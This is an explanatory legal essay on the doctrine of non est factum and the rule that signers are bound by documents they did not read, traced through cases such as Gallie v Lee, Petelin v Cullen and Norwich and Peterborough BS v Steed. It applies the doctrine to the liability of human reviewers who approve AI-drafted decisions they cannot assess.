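# Non Est Factum and Liability for Approving AI Outputs the Approver Cannot Understand

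## Being bound by a signature and approving an AI's output

*Non est factum*, Latin for "not my deed", is a plea in the common law, the largely judge-made law that England shares with Australia, Canada and many other countries. Someone who signed a document under a fundamental mistake about what it was can ask a court to treat it as void. Courts rarely agree. The plea fails unless the signer proves that they took care. *The Narrow Doctrine of Non Est Factum Under English Common Law* (Mason, 2014) traces the plea to a sixteenth-century case about people who could not read and had signed a deed after someone read it out to them wrongly.

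Organisations now use AI systems to draft decisions, and many ask an employee to approve each draft before it takes effect. Some of those employees have neither the time nor the means to assess what they approve. When an approved output does harm, the approver's position resembles that of a person who signed a document without reading it, which lawyers have considered for more than four hundred years.

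### The signature rule

The law starts from a strict rule that a person who signs a document they know to contain contractual terms is bound by those terms, whether or not they have read them. The usual example is the Divisional Court's decision in *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934). Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café in Llandudno, bought a cigarette vending machine through two travelling salesmen and signed an order form. The machine jammed, and mechanics could not fix it. She sued on the warranty of fitness for purpose that the law ordinarily reads into a sale. The seller relied on a small-print clause, which she had not read, excluding every warranty not stated on the form. The county court judge sided with her because the seller had done too little to draw her attention to the clause, but Scrutton and Maugham, the two judges who heard the appeal, reversed his decision. Scrutton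 said that once a party has signed, absent fraud or misrepresentation, "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Maugham agreed, though he wished that such an important clause had been in larger print.

The county court judge had taken his test from cases about railway and cloakroom tickets. Customers don't sign tickets, so a company that wants to rely on the conditions has to show that the customer knew or ought to have known of them. The company doesn't have to show this when the customer has signed a document containing the conditions.

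Seventy years later the same rule decided the High Court of Australia's *Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (2004). An operations manager had signed a haulier's form immediately below a printed request to read the conditions on the back, but had not read those conditions, which excluded the haulier's liability. The haulier then let consignments of flu vaccine reach the wrong temperature, and the vaccine's distributor, for whom the manager's firm had arranged the transport, lost a judgment worth about A$683,000. According to the judges, a signature conveys to a reasonable reader that the signer either has read and approved the contents or is willing to take a chance on them. They added that the point applies well beyond contracts. People often sign legal instruments that they have not fully read or understood, and outsiders can rely on those instruments only because the signature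 binds the signer anyway.

The rule does not apply in cases of fraud, misrepresentation or non est factum, and legislation in most common-law countries now lets judges relieve some of the hardship it causes. Ontario's Court of Appeal went further in *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978), where it held a customer to a signed standard form only so far as the company could reasonably believe that he had agreed to its terms. Companies often know that customers don't read those terms. In all three disputes, though, the signer was risking their own money or that of a business they were acting for.

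### Void, voidable and the onus of proof

A void document never had any legal effect, while a voidable one has effect until the wronged party gets a court to set it aside. The wronged party may lose that chance once an outsider has paid or lent money relying on the document.

Whether a transfer is void or only voidable can determine whether an owner loses the value of a house, as in *Norwich and Peterborough BS v Steed* (1992), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Michael Steed had emigrated to California and given his mother a power of attorney, a legal authority to act for him, that covered the sale of his London house. His sister and her husband obtained the mother's signature on a transfer of the house to themselves, borrowed £15,000 against it from a building society, and fell behind on the payments. The trial judge held that the sister's fraud made the transfer voidable.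 Steed therefore got his name back on the register, but the building society kept its mortgage, and by the time of the appeal the debt exceeded the value of the house. If the transfer had been void, the building society would have lost its mortgage.

The building society was an *innocent third party*, one that relied on the signed document without knowing, or having reason to suspect, how it came to be signed. It was also the *enforcer*, the party seeking to hold the signer to the document. An enforcer need not be innocent. In *Petelin v Cullen* (1975), an Australian case summarised by Legal Helpdesk Lawyers, the enforcer was a would-be buyer of land whose agent had asked the owner, who had little English, to sign for a $50 payment. The document actually extended the buyer's option on the land. The judges did not regard the buyer as innocent, and the owner kept his land.

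*Onus* means the burden of proving a point in court, and it matters most when evidence is missing. Steed's mother died before the trial. She had left a statement denying that the signature was hers, but a handwriting expert then concluded that it very probably was. Lord Justice Scott remarked on appeal that the trial judge could have ended his analysis there. The side that disowns a signature has to prove its case, and nobody could give reliable evidence of what she had understood when she signed.

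### Two kinds of carelessness

Lawyers mostly use "negligence" for a tort, a civil wrong in which one person breaches a duty of care owed to another and must pay for the resulting damage. The injured person normally has to prove the duty, the breach and the damage that resulted. Judges have often used the same word for carelessness in non est factum, but there it means only that the signer did not take reasonable precautions to find out what the document was. A careless signer need not have owed anyone a duty and pays no damages, but loses the defence, so the document takes effect as written.

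English judges once treated carelessness in signing a document as the tort of negligence. In *Carlisle and Cumberland Banking Company v Bragg* (1911), they held that a signer could be negligent only if they owed a duty to whoever acted on the document, so a careless signer could disown it even when a stranger had relied on it. The House of Lords disapproved that decision in *Gallie v Lee* (1970). In 1975, in a passage that Mason quotes, the High Court of Australia described the distinction between such carelessness and the tort as settled "beyond any shadow of doubt".

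Côté (1972), in *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum-Error as to Identity of Parties*, accepted the distinction but disliked what the House of Lords had done with it. He imagined a busy man who signs and posts a large pile of papers without reading them, including a draft contract that had been mixed in by mistake from another pile. Someone notices within a few days, and nobody is worse off. Côté questioned why a court should hold the man to the contract just because he was careless. He saw a strong case for barring the plea when the carelessness has led someone to change position to their detriment, but no good case otherwise.

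A person who approves AI outputs in bulk is much like Côté's busy man, but can be careless in both senses at once. Someone who approves a refusal letter without reading it has failed to find out what they were putting their name to. They may also have failed the person whose claim they refused, if the law places them under a duty to that person. Only the second failure wrongs anyone else, and the onus is reversed, so the person harmed has to prove it.

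### The people around an AI system

The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI system. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work and decides who reviews the outputs. The *reviewer* is the person the deployer asks to approve or reject an output or action before it takes effect. The *affected person* is an outsider, such as a patient or customer, harmed by an approved output.

A *sign-off* is a recorded human approval, whether the reviewer writes a name or clicks a button. *Rubber-stamping* is approval without an assessment that could have led to rejection. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, since the drafts may have been good. Even a reviewer who reads every line is rubber-stamping if nothing on the screen could have led them to reject the draft.

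In a hypothetical case, an insurer's AI system drafts decisions on claims, and one reviewer approves 300 of them in a seven-hour day, or one every 84 seconds without breaks. The reviewer cannot see the model's reasons and could not follow them if they were shown. One of the 300 decisions wrongly refuses a claim, and the claimant suffers a serious loss. The insurer is the deployer, the claimant is the affected person, and the developer is the separate company that built the system. Nobody would expect a reviewer to catch every bad draft at that pace, though it would take an experiment to find out how many they would catch.

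### Three questions in one

"The reviewer approved it, so the reviewer is responsible" sounds like a single claim. It runs together three questions that can have different answers.

In English law, the refusal cannot be the AI system's act. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement binds no court, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026). On the Taskforce's analysis, an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable for anything. The refusal must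 therefore be the act of a person or an organisation, and the obvious candidate is the insurer in whose name it was sent.

*Foreman v Great Western Railway* (1878), which the High Court of Australia discussed in its vaccine judgment, supports the same conclusion. A cattle owner sent his animals by train in the charge of an illiterate drover, who signed the railway's terms, including an exclusion clause. The judges held the owner to the clause as if he had signed the terms himself without reading them.

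Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and the law firm Proskauer notes that under this statute automated tools can form a contract that binds their user even if no individual reviewed what the tools did. Refusing an insurance claim is different from forming a contract, but the statute suggests that a refusal could be the insurer's own decision whether or not a reviewer approved it. If so, the reviewer's sign-off would have to matter for some other reason, if it matters at all.

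The Taskforce distinguishes liability that a party takes on voluntarily, as by contract, from liability that the law imposes regardless. An insurance policy is a contract, so if it covered the claim, the insurer owes the money however careful or careless its reviewer was. Compensation for the further loss may depend on whether somebody breached a duty of care, and the reviewer's conduct is relevant to that. An employer can be *vicariously liable*, which means answerable for a wrong that someone else committed. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* explains that an employer generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool commits no wrong in law, but can be for an employee who uses the tool negligently. The reviewer's involvement may therefore give the claimant a way to recover money from the insurer that the tool alone would not.

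Some organisations also have a *non-delegable duty*, which means they stay liable for a breach even after giving the task to someone else. Mills & Reeve report the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust, which cannot escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer.

After the claimant is paid, the loss may still have to be divided among the reviewer, the deployer and the developer. The same NHS trust can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, so the party that pays the patient may not bear the final loss. The developer may have tried to limit its share in advance through its contract terms. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did, and asked users to cover claims arising from their use. The firm also foresees users who grow accustomed to a tool,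 approve its transactions without vetting them, and then try to shift the liability to the developer. The insurer's reviewer has no such terms to rely on, and could lose nothing or could lose their career.

Judges have long said, as Chief Justice Latham of Australia did in *Wilton v Farnworth* (1948), that a person unwilling to take a chance on a document's terms should not sign until they understand them. Harriet L'Estrange could have followed that advice and gone without her cigarette machine, but a reviewer with 84 seconds and no access to the reasons could follow it only by approving nothing, which would mean refusing to do the job. Do the rule about careless signing and the judges' reasons for it show who should bear the loss when a person approves an AI output that they could not assess? If so, is the careless signer in the example the reviewer who clicked or the insurer that set the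 pace?

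## What a signer must prove to disown a signed document

### From a misread deed to a bill of exchange

Taken literally, non est factum is the plea of a person who never signed the deed, for example because somebody forged the signature. People who did sign have used the same plea since *Thoroughgood's Case* (1582). Thoroughgood, who could not read, was owed rent by a tenant. He sealed a deed after a bystander told him that it released only the tenant's arrears, but it gave up all his claims, including to the land. The judges held that it was not his deed, even though a stranger rather than the tenant had misdescribed it. *Shulter's Case* (1611), which the case summary *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* lists among the precedents, gave the same protection to a man of 115 who had heard a deed read out wrongly.

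Even then, an illiterate person could refuse to seal a deed until somebody read it aloud, but was bound by it if they sealed it without asking for a reading. The requirement that signers take care is therefore about as old as the plea.

In *Not My Doctrine?*, Connell (2016) describes how judges widened the plea in the nineteenth century, from deeds to written contracts and from blind and illiterate people to literate ones who had not been careless. The leading case was *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869). Mackinnon, an old man with poor sight, signed the back of a paper after a man named Callow told him it was a guarantee like one he had given before. It was in fact a bill of exchange for £3,000, a written order to pay that can pass from hand to hand like money. Foster acquired the bill honestly and sued on it. The jury found that Mackinnon had not been negligent. The appeal judges approved the trial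 judge's direction to the jury but ordered a new trial without giving their reasons. Mr Justice Byles explained that a signature has no force when the signer's mind did not go with it. He extended the plea to a person who "for some reason (not implying negligence) forbears to read". Judges disagreed about the words in brackets for the next hundred years.

### Mrs Gallie's house

Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, held a house in Dagenham on a long lease at a low rent, which made her its owner for most purposes. She trusted her nephew, Parkin, and gave him the title deeds, intending to give him the house immediately. She knew that he wanted to raise money on it and that his business associate, Lee, would help him. Connell adds that she expected to live there for the rest of her life.

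In June 1962 Lee brought her a document. She had broken her spectacles and could not read it, so she asked what it was, and Lee told her it was the deed of gift to her nephew. She signed, and the nephew signed as witness. In fact the document sold the house to Lee for £3,000, which he never paid and nobody intended him to pay. The nephew had arranged for Lee to borrow against the house and repay him by instalments, so he was not deceived in the way his aunt was. Lee mortgaged the house to the Anglia Building Society for £2,000, spent the money on his own debts and defaulted.

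When the building society sought possession, Mrs Gallie, at her nephew's prompting, sued it and Lee for a declaration that the sale was void. The trial judge believed her, found that she would never have contemplated selling or giving the house to Lee, and granted the declaration. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and in November 1970 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, dismissed her appeal. She had died between the hearing and the judgment, and her executrix took her place, which is why lawyers usually cite *Gallie v Lee* as *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*.

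She lost on both points she had to prove. The document was not different enough from the one she had in mind. She had meant to part with the house so that her nephew could raise money on it with Lee's help, and she did part with it and Lee did raise money on it. The Lords did not think that the identity of the recipient changed the nature of what she had done, though it was presumably what mattered most to her. She had also been careless. Viscount Dilhorne thought it sad that an old lady should suffer for Lee's misconduct, but she had been content to trust the two men and could not escape the consequences at the expense of a lender that had relied on her deed.

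The result is harsh, since she did ask what the document was, and the man she asked lied to her. It also does little to show where the boundary lies, because Lord Reid thought her appeal would fail however the law was stated. The case produced five speeches. Lord Reid wanted several in different words because he thought later judges would treat a single speech as a definition.

### Who may plead

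Lord Reid treated some other signers as being in the same position as the blind and the illiterate. They are people who, permanently or temporarily and through no fault of their own, cannot have any real understanding of a particular document without explanation, whether because of defective education, illness or innate incapacity. The test depends on the document, so someone who reads a newspaper easily might still qualify when signing a complicated deed. It also assumes that an explanation would help. The causes he listed are all facts about the signer, so they do not cover a document that no reader could understand.

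He did not exclude people of full capacity, but thought they could succeed only in very exceptional circumstances. Being too busy or too lazy to look at the document was never an excuse, and relying on someone they trusted was generally not one either. They had the best chance if they had been led to believe that the document did not affect their legal rights.

Yardley was a signer of that kind. He signed a guarantee of a company's lease believing he was witnessing other people's signatures. Estates Gazette's *Trustees of Beardsley Theobalds Retirement Benefit Scheme v Yardley* records that the judge upheld his plea in 2011, because the words and actions of a man called M in the report had reasonably led him to that belief. M had also misled the landlords, but the judge thought their difficulties in completing the lease should have prompted them to ask whether Yardley was really prepared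 to give a guarantee.

Textbook writers and judges still disagree about whether an able adult must meet a separate requirement. Connell found that some sources require some incapacity, while others accept trickery as an alternative. A third group, including a 1994 New Zealand High Court decision, has no separate requirement and treats capacity and trickery as evidence of whether the signer took care. On that view, an educated signer may plead non est factum like anyone else but will find it harder to explain why they didn't read the document.

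### A large mistake, actually made

The document must also differ greatly from what the signer took it to be. Lord Hodson said the difference must go to the root of the matter. Viscount Dilhorne said it must be so fundamental that the signer never intended to execute the document. Lord Wilberforce required a transaction essentially different in substance or kind from the one intended, so that consent was totally lacking. Lord Reid excluded mistakes about legal effect, so a person who knows they are signing a guarantee but believes nobody could enforce it cannot use the plea.

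Before 1970, judges asked whether the signer was mistaken about the character of the document or only about its contents. In *Howatson v Webb* (1907), a solicitor's clerk signed a mortgage of property he held as his employer's nominee, thinking it was a deed transferring the property. He lost because he knew the deed dealt with the property. Connell thinks the Lords were sensible to drop this distinction, which was confusing and hard to justify.

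A signer who proves care still has to prove a large enough mistake. In *National Provincial Bank v Jackson* (1886), decided under the older approach, two sisters signed deeds without reading them because they relied on their brother, a solicitor. Lord Justice Cotton did not consider them negligent, but they lost because they knew the deeds had something to do with their houses.

Some signers fail because they had no belief about the document that could be mistaken. Lord Reid observed that many people sign whatever their solicitor puts in front of them without asking what it is for. They may be astonished later, but they never believed the document was something else. To hold such a belief, he said, they would have had to take some steps, or receive some information, that gave them grounds for it. Lord Justice Buckley had made a related point in *Carlisle and Cumberland Banking Company v Bragg*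 (1911), in a passage reproduced in Alexi's *A man's deed is not a man's act and deed*. Buckley said that a deed can be a man's own even if he does not know what it contains, because he may be content to adopt it regardless.

The plea can succeed for a signer who lacks the mental capacity to form any belief about the document. Patrick Ford, who had a congenital intellectual impairment and could not read, signed a loan agreement and a mortgage over his home with no understanding of either. Bright Law's *Case note* reports that the New South Wales Court of Appeal held both documents void in 2009. Neither Ford nor the solicitor's trusting client had any belief about what they were signing, but the client could have found out by asking. A successful plea still leaves open what a borrower must give back when the loan is void, a question that *Incapacity, Non Est Factum and Unjust Enrichment* (Bant,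 2009) examines in Ford's case.

### Carelessness

Lord Wilberforce's statement of the exclusion is the usual one. Other people may rely on a signed document once it leaves the signer's possession, so signers must take as much care over what they sign as "the normal man of prudence" would. Those who don't cannot deny liability under the document. He left negotiable instruments, such as Mackinnon's bill, to whatever special rules might apply to them.

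He had two sorts of careless signer in mind. The first is a person of ordinary education and competence who chooses to sign without finding out what the document is for and what it does. The second tries to find out, or at least does not decide against it, but fails to take ordinary precautions against being deceived. Both lose against an innocent third party. This is harsh on the second, who may have been the target of a skilful fraud, and most of the argument in court is about what precautions were ordinary for a person in that signer's position.

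Viscount Dilhorne doubted that ordinary precautions always include reading. He imagined an elderly spinster who could not tell a mortgage from a conveyance (a deed transferring ownership of land) and who might be "none the wiser" after reading the document. He was inclined to think the law should not expect the same care from her as from others, and he would not say that every literate person who fails to read is careless. Lord Wilberforce likewise thought the care required depended on the signer's circumstances, but he required even people who were illiterate, blind or lacking in understanding to act responsibly and carefully.

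Neither judge excused everyone who cannot understand what they sign. A careful person who would learn nothing from reading a document does something else, such as asking for an explanation, and Lord Reid denied the plea to anyone who had not taken the trouble to learn at least the document's general effect. A man who could not understand English met this standard in an English appeal reported by Estates Gazette. He had relied on the people present when he signed a transfer. The judges agreed that he had acted responsibly and carefully in his particular circumstances, and his plea succeeded.

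Mrs Gallie had relied on the people present as well. But she could read once her spectacles were mended, and nothing in the reported facts suggests that the document was urgent. It isn't obvious that this difference justifies such different results, because someone who can't read English could find an independent translator, just as Mrs Gallie could have found an optician.

The signer also bears the burden of proof, which makes the defence harder still. They must prove both what they believed and that they took care in forming that belief, often many years later. Mrs Gallie's trial ended nearly six years after she signed. The man who could not understand English won partly because the trial judge had watched him give evidence and thought him truthful. A signer can lose even when the other side calls no evidence, as Theresia Exner did in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *0842729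 B.C. Ltd. v. Bank of Montreal* (2026). The bank called no witness who had dealt with her, so nobody contradicted her account of the relevant meetings, but it did not amount to a defence.

### Why Bragg had to go

For nearly sixty years after *Bragg*, English law did not apply the carelessness exclusion in this form. A man called Rigg got Bragg to sign a guarantee of Rigg's debts to a bank by telling him that it replaced an insurance document the rain had spoiled. Under the older rule, a negligent signer lost the plea, and the jury found that Bragg had been negligent. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that he was not liable, because he owed the bank no duty of care, and it confined the older rule to negotiable instruments. After Mrs Gallie's case, which writers often describe as overruling *Bragg*, the bank would win on the same jury finding.

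Besides requiring no duty of care and putting the burden of proof on the signer, the present rule applies a different standard of care from the tort of negligence. Tort generally requires people to act as a reasonable person would and makes little allowance for inexperience, whereas Viscount Dilhorne was prepared to consider what reading the document could have achieved for the particular signer. English judges can also divide the loss when both sides to a negligence claim were at fault, but they cannot partly enforce a deed to reflect shared fault. A signer who falls slightly short of proving care therefore bears everything the document imposes, as does one who never looked at it.

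Canada took longer to abandon *Bragg*. Its Supreme Court followed the decision in 1956, over the dissent of Justice Cartwright, who would not have confined the negligence rule to negotiable instruments. Côté later asked in *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum-Error as to Identity of Parties* whether Canadian judges should follow the House of Lords, and the Supreme Court decided that they should. In 1985, Saskatchewan's appeal judges quoted Cartwright's position on the negligence rule with apparent approval, as Alexi's *The Court of Appeal ruled that the exception arising under the principle* shows.

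In *Marvco Color Research v Harris* (1982), the Harrises signed a mortgage of their home without reading it because their daughter's partner had told them that it merely corrected the date on an earlier one. The lender, Marvco, knew nothing of this. The trial judge accepted that the partner had totally misrepresented the document, which explained the Harrises' mistake, but they lost because they had been careless. Alexi's *What are the reasons for judgment in cases involving careless signing?* includes a 1997 decision in which Alberta's appeal judges took *Marvco* to mean that a finding of carelessness seems to exclude the plea of non est factum altogether. The carelessness in the Alberta case was beyond dispute because one of the documents was short, very clear and written in layman's language.

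### Enforcers who are not innocent

These strict rules are meant to protect only people like the Anglia Building Society, who relied on a document they had no reason to suspect. The High Court of Australia made this limit explicit in *Petelin v Cullen* (1975). Petelin was the landowner who thought he was signing for $50. Cullen's six-month option to buy the land had already lapsed when his agent, Clements, asked Petelin to sign the letter extending it. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers recount that the trial judge upheld Petelin's plea, the New South Wales Court of Appeal ordered him to sell, and the High Court restored the trial judge's decision.

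The High Court required signers to prove they had not been careless, "at least as against innocent persons". The judges thought Petelin had been careful. He could not understand the document and relied on what Cullen's agent, Clements, told him, and according to Case Judgments' *Petelin v Cullen (1975)* it would have been too difficult for him to take it to a solicitor. But Petelin did not need to have been careful, because Cullen was not innocent. The judges found it scarcely conceivable that Cullen did not know what Clements had said and done, and held him responsible for it even if he did not know. Clements had also seen, when he negotiated the original option, that Petelin could not understand the agreement. Someone who enforces a document is therefore responsible for what their agent says and notices while obtaining the signature.

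English judges have been less direct. In *Lloyds Bank v Waterhouse* (1993), a father who could not read signed a guarantee of up to £110,000 when his son borrowed to buy a farm. He thought the guarantee covered only the loan for the land, but it covered everything his son owed the bank, including an overdraft and a loan for working capital. All three judges released him, but *A Guarantee Signed by Mistake* shows that their reasons differed. Lord Justice Purchas held that the father had made out non est factum and also that the bank had negligently misrepresented the document. Lord Justice Woolf accepted the misrepresentation but not non est factum, and Sir Edward Eveleigh also preferred to decide the case on misrepresentation.

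In an explanation quoted in *Lloyds Bank PLC v Waterhouse*, Woolf noted that signers who plead non est factum usually complain of a trick by an outsider, whereas the father who signed here said the bank itself had misled him. The plea is kept narrow partly to protect other people who rely on the document. That reason did not apply here, and making the father satisfy all the plea's requirements might burden him unfairly. Still, Woolf didn't want to create a second, more lenient version of non est factum for such cases. He preferred to leave them to the law of misrepresentation, where the question is what the party enforcing the document said.

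Connell notes that non est factum is odd among related pleas because its standard statement mentions only the signer. Duress, undue influence, misrepresentation and most kinds of mistake also require a judge to consider what the enforcer did or knew. In Australia, *Petelin* makes the enforcer's conduct or knowledge relevant to non est factum too. Elsewhere, a signer whom the enforcer deceived will usually do better with another plea.

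### Guarantees signed unread, 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent cases involve small companies whose lenders or suppliers wanted a personal guarantee. In one, Exner, who ran a spa and hair salon with her husband, had told her bank that she wanted a government-backed loan to protect her retirement savings. A bank employee suggested a suitable scheme and said that the government would guarantee the loans, but did not mention a personal guarantee. Exner signed two personal guarantees without reading them. When the business failed, the bank obtained judgment against her for C$281,733 plus interest.

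Under the current Canadian test, as the appeal judges stated it, the signer has to prove that they were fundamentally mistaken about the nature of the document, that a misrepresentation led them to sign it, and that they were not careless. Exner could not point to any positive statement that the bank would not require a guarantee from her, and the judges did not treat the employee's silence as one. She and her husband had also looked at a document which said that owners were expected to guarantee up to 25% of the loan. The bank was a party to the transaction, but because it had not misrepresented anything, she still bore the consequences of not reading what she signed.

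A signer's work experience can defeat a plea of non est factum that at first looks promising. Mondaq's *Don't sign if you don't know what you're signing* describes a 2025 Ontario appeal involving an immigrant with limited English who had spent most of her life as a stay-at-home mother. She guaranteed the debts of a company of which her son was an officer, and said that she had neither read the guarantee nor understood its significance. But she was also a real estate agent who regularly dealt with standard forms. The judges agreed that she ought to have known what the document was, and that if she had neither read it nor taken legal advice, the failure was her own.

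Jennifer Ashe, an Irish company director, did slightly better in the same year. She signed a guarantee at a supplier's branch without reading it. She said the manager had asked her to sign something to get the company's account working again. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that the supplier wanted immediate judgment for about €121,550. Mr Justice O'Higgins agreed that, on her own version of events, she had taken no care, and he noted that the word "guarantee" was in bold print at the top and bottom of the form. He still sent the case to a full hearing, because the two sides disagreed about what had happened at the meetings and the extent of any negligence was a matter for trial.

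Signers have gained little by pleading a lack of time. In the Singapore High Court case *Ethoz Capital Ltd v Goken Aesthetics Practice Pte Ltd and others* (July 2026), a doctor had guaranteed a S$600,000 loan to the clinic company of which he was a director. He said that others had rushed him into signing at an unplanned meeting and told him that his signature was merely procedural. He relied on mistake and misrepresentation rather than non est factum. The judge found no evidence that anyone at the meeting had given him that assurance, and accepted that the lender's representative had explained the guarantee to him. The court therefore did not decide the case of a signer who had no time to look at the document and received no explanation. Lord Reid's remark about people who are too busy counts against such a signer, although he may have meant people who were busy by choice.

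Disputes over electronic signing can also turn on whether the defendant signed at all. Min-It's *Western Australia Supreme Court rules Docusigned signature on document invalid* describes a 2024 case in which the judge saw no substance, on the evidence so far, in a lender's claim that the defendant had signed an agreement through Docusign. NCLC (2025), the National Consumer Law Center in the United States, advises that a consumer can ask whether an impostor visited the website and whether the electronic signature was properly connected to terms buried elsewhere in its pages. In *Simmons v. Sunco Capital LLC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, the borrower alleged both forgery and fraud, saying that she had never knowingly signed a loan agreement. An allegation of forgery fits the literal meaning of non est factum, "it is not my deed". If a lender proves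 that the right person clicked, that person's belief and care matter just as they would on paper.

### Fraud in the factum

American law covers many of the same cases under *fraud in the factum*, which is fraud about what the document is, such as passing off a promissory note as a delivery receipt. In fraud in the inducement, by contrast, the signer understands what the document is but is lied to about the reasons for signing it, as when a seller falsely says that a car has never crashed.

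Section 3-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the American states have enacted with variations, covers cheques, promissory notes and similar instruments. It gives signers a defence if fraud induced them to sign "with neither knowledge nor reasonable opportunity to learn" of the instrument's character or its essential terms. The defence works even against a *holder in due course*, broadly someone who paid for the instrument in good faith and without notice of the problem. Most other defences, including fraud in the inducement, fail against such a holder. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* applies a similar test to contracts generally.

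The official comment to the Code lists factors for deciding whether a signer had a reasonable opportunity to learn what they were signing. These include the signer's education, business experience and ability to read English, whether they had good reason to trust the person who described the document, whether anyone else was available to explain it, and whether there was an apparent need to act without delay. Mrs Gallie, Petelin and the Ontario estate agent could all have argued much the same cases using these factors.

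English judges, however, focus on whether the signer was careful, while American judges focus on whether the signer had a real chance to find out what they were signing. The result is usually the same, since a person who ignores a good chance to find out is careless. It could differ for a signer who was short of time, because the American comment makes urgency relevant, while Lord Reid mentioned being busy only to dismiss it. Neither version helps a signer whom nobody deceived, because the Code requires fraud and the Canadian test requires a misrepresentation.

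### A principal whose agent did not understand

In all of these cases except *Norwich and Peterborough BS v Steed* (1992), the person who wanted to disown the document had signed it personally or was alleged to have done so. Michael Steed's mother had signed the transfer of his house under a power of attorney he had given her. The England and Wales Court of Appeal therefore had to decide whether a principal can disown a document because the agent did not understand it. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the relationship between a deployer and its reviewer.

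There was some evidence that Mrs Steed did not even know that she had the power. Her daughter had taken the document to California for Mrs Steed's son to sign and brought it back, and nobody could show that either of them had told Mrs Steed about it. The solicitors who prepared the transfer never spoke to her about the sale. Despite the weakness of the evidence, the trial judge accepted her statement that she had not known what she was signing, and that she trusted her daughter enough to sign anything put in front of her.

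Even on that basis the plea failed. Mrs Steed did not claim to have thought the transfer was a different kind of document. She had no particular belief about it, so she was in the same position as Lord Reid's trusting client.

Steed's barrister replied that if Mrs Steed did not know about the power of attorney, she could not have known that she was dealing with her son's property. On this argument, she must have thought she was signing something about her own affairs, which was a mistake about the essential character of the document. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss saw a difficulty with this during the hearing. If Mrs Steed was competent to hold the power, she was careless not to find out what the transfer was before signing it. If she was not competent, the question was why her son had appointed her. Lord Justice Scott, who gave the main judgment, said that a person who appoints an attorney incapable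 of understanding a simple transfer can hardly be allowed to disown the transfer because the attorney did not understand it.

He dealt with her ignorance of the power of attorney in the same way. Steed had spoken to his mother by telephone at about the time he signed it. If he failed to tell her that she was now his attorney, that was his own carelessness, and he could not rely on her ignorance against an innocent lender. The carelessness exclusion therefore applied to the principal for his choice of agent and his failure to inform her, apart from her own conduct in signing.

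Scott's reasoning depends on Steed's own omissions and on the building society having had no part in the fraud. He did not hold that a principal must always answer for an agent's confusion. A principal who chose a competent attorney and told her everything would not have made Steed's omissions, but he would still face the other half of Butler-Sloss's dilemma, because a competent attorney who signs without asking is careless herself.

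Steed also argued that the power of attorney allowed his mother to sell the house but not to give it away, and that the transfer was outside that power because the £24,500 price was a sham. Scott rejected that as well. The document looked like an ordinary sale by an attorney with power to sell, and a purchaser need not inquire into the substance of the transaction.

In all four earlier cases cited to the judges, a deceived signer had lost to an innocent third party who had acquired rights under the document. Scott treated the problem as a choice between two victims of the same fraud, which the law almost always resolves in favour of the one who relied on the signature. He acknowledged later in his judgment that the choice before him was less stark. Because the house was registered land, the building society would have been entitled to compensation from public funds if it had lost its mortgage,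 whereas Steed was entitled to none if the mortgage stood.

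## Why the law makes the careless signer bear the loss

The people who most deserved to pay in these cases usually couldn't. David Hammond, Michael Steed's brother-in-law, was bankrupt, and Lee had spent what he borrowed, so the loss had to fall on one of the people they had deceived.

In the England and Wales Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Scott preferred the lender because the signer had "enabled the fraud to be carried out" by letting a false document go into circulation. Mason finds this reasoning sensible and just, and thinks it may protect an innocent lender even against a signer who took reasonable precautions. Taken that far, it would abolish the plea, because everyone who has pleaded non est factum over a document they really signed, including those who won, let that document go into circulation. The lender also enabled the fraud by making the loan. Judges and scholars have offered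 several fuller explanations of why the signer's carelessness should decide who bears the loss.

### Consent

In *Foster v Mackinnon*, Mr Justice Byles started from the idea that a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Someone whose mind did not go with their signature never agreed, so in law they never signed. Lord Wilberforce endorsed this in Mrs Gallie's case and added that the lack of consent is what matters, however it came about.

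Contract law does not follow the first premise. Harriet L'Estrange lost her case even though she never agreed to the small print in any ordinary sense. Connell objects, as Lord Reid and the contract scholar Mindy Chen-Wishart did before him, that the explanation covers far too much, since one party's lack of consent has never been enough to show that there is no contract. The explanation also gives no reason why the defence excludes careless signers, since they consent no more than careful ones do.

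In *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum-Error as to Identity of Parties*, Côté complained that the Lords dwelt on whether Mrs Gallie was at fault without mentioning whether she had really consented. He also objected that they spoke of the heavy burden on the signer as if anyone who sues on a contract were automatically entitled to win. He thought that holding a signer liable for carelessness needs its own justification, such as harm to someone who relied on the document.

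### A compromise with people who rely on signatures

Lord Wilberforce also explained the rule as a compromise between two aims. The law should relieve people who did not consent to what they signed, but it should also protect people who rely on a document that looks properly signed and who often have no means of knowing the signer's condition. It can't fully do both, so it allows the plea only to careful people who made a large mistake. Lord Reid, in the House of Lords, feared that a wider plea would "shake the confidence of those who habitually and rightly rely on signatures".

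This accounts for the carelessness exclusion. A signer who could have prevented the mistake has a weaker claim to sympathy, while the person who relied on the document has as strong a claim as before. But a textbook summary from Oxford University Press criticises the law for failing to balance the two interests openly in cases with a third party. The judge asks whether the document is void, and if it is, an innocent lender loses its security however much it has lent. Judges did any balancing when they settled the rule, and they do not repeat it in each case.

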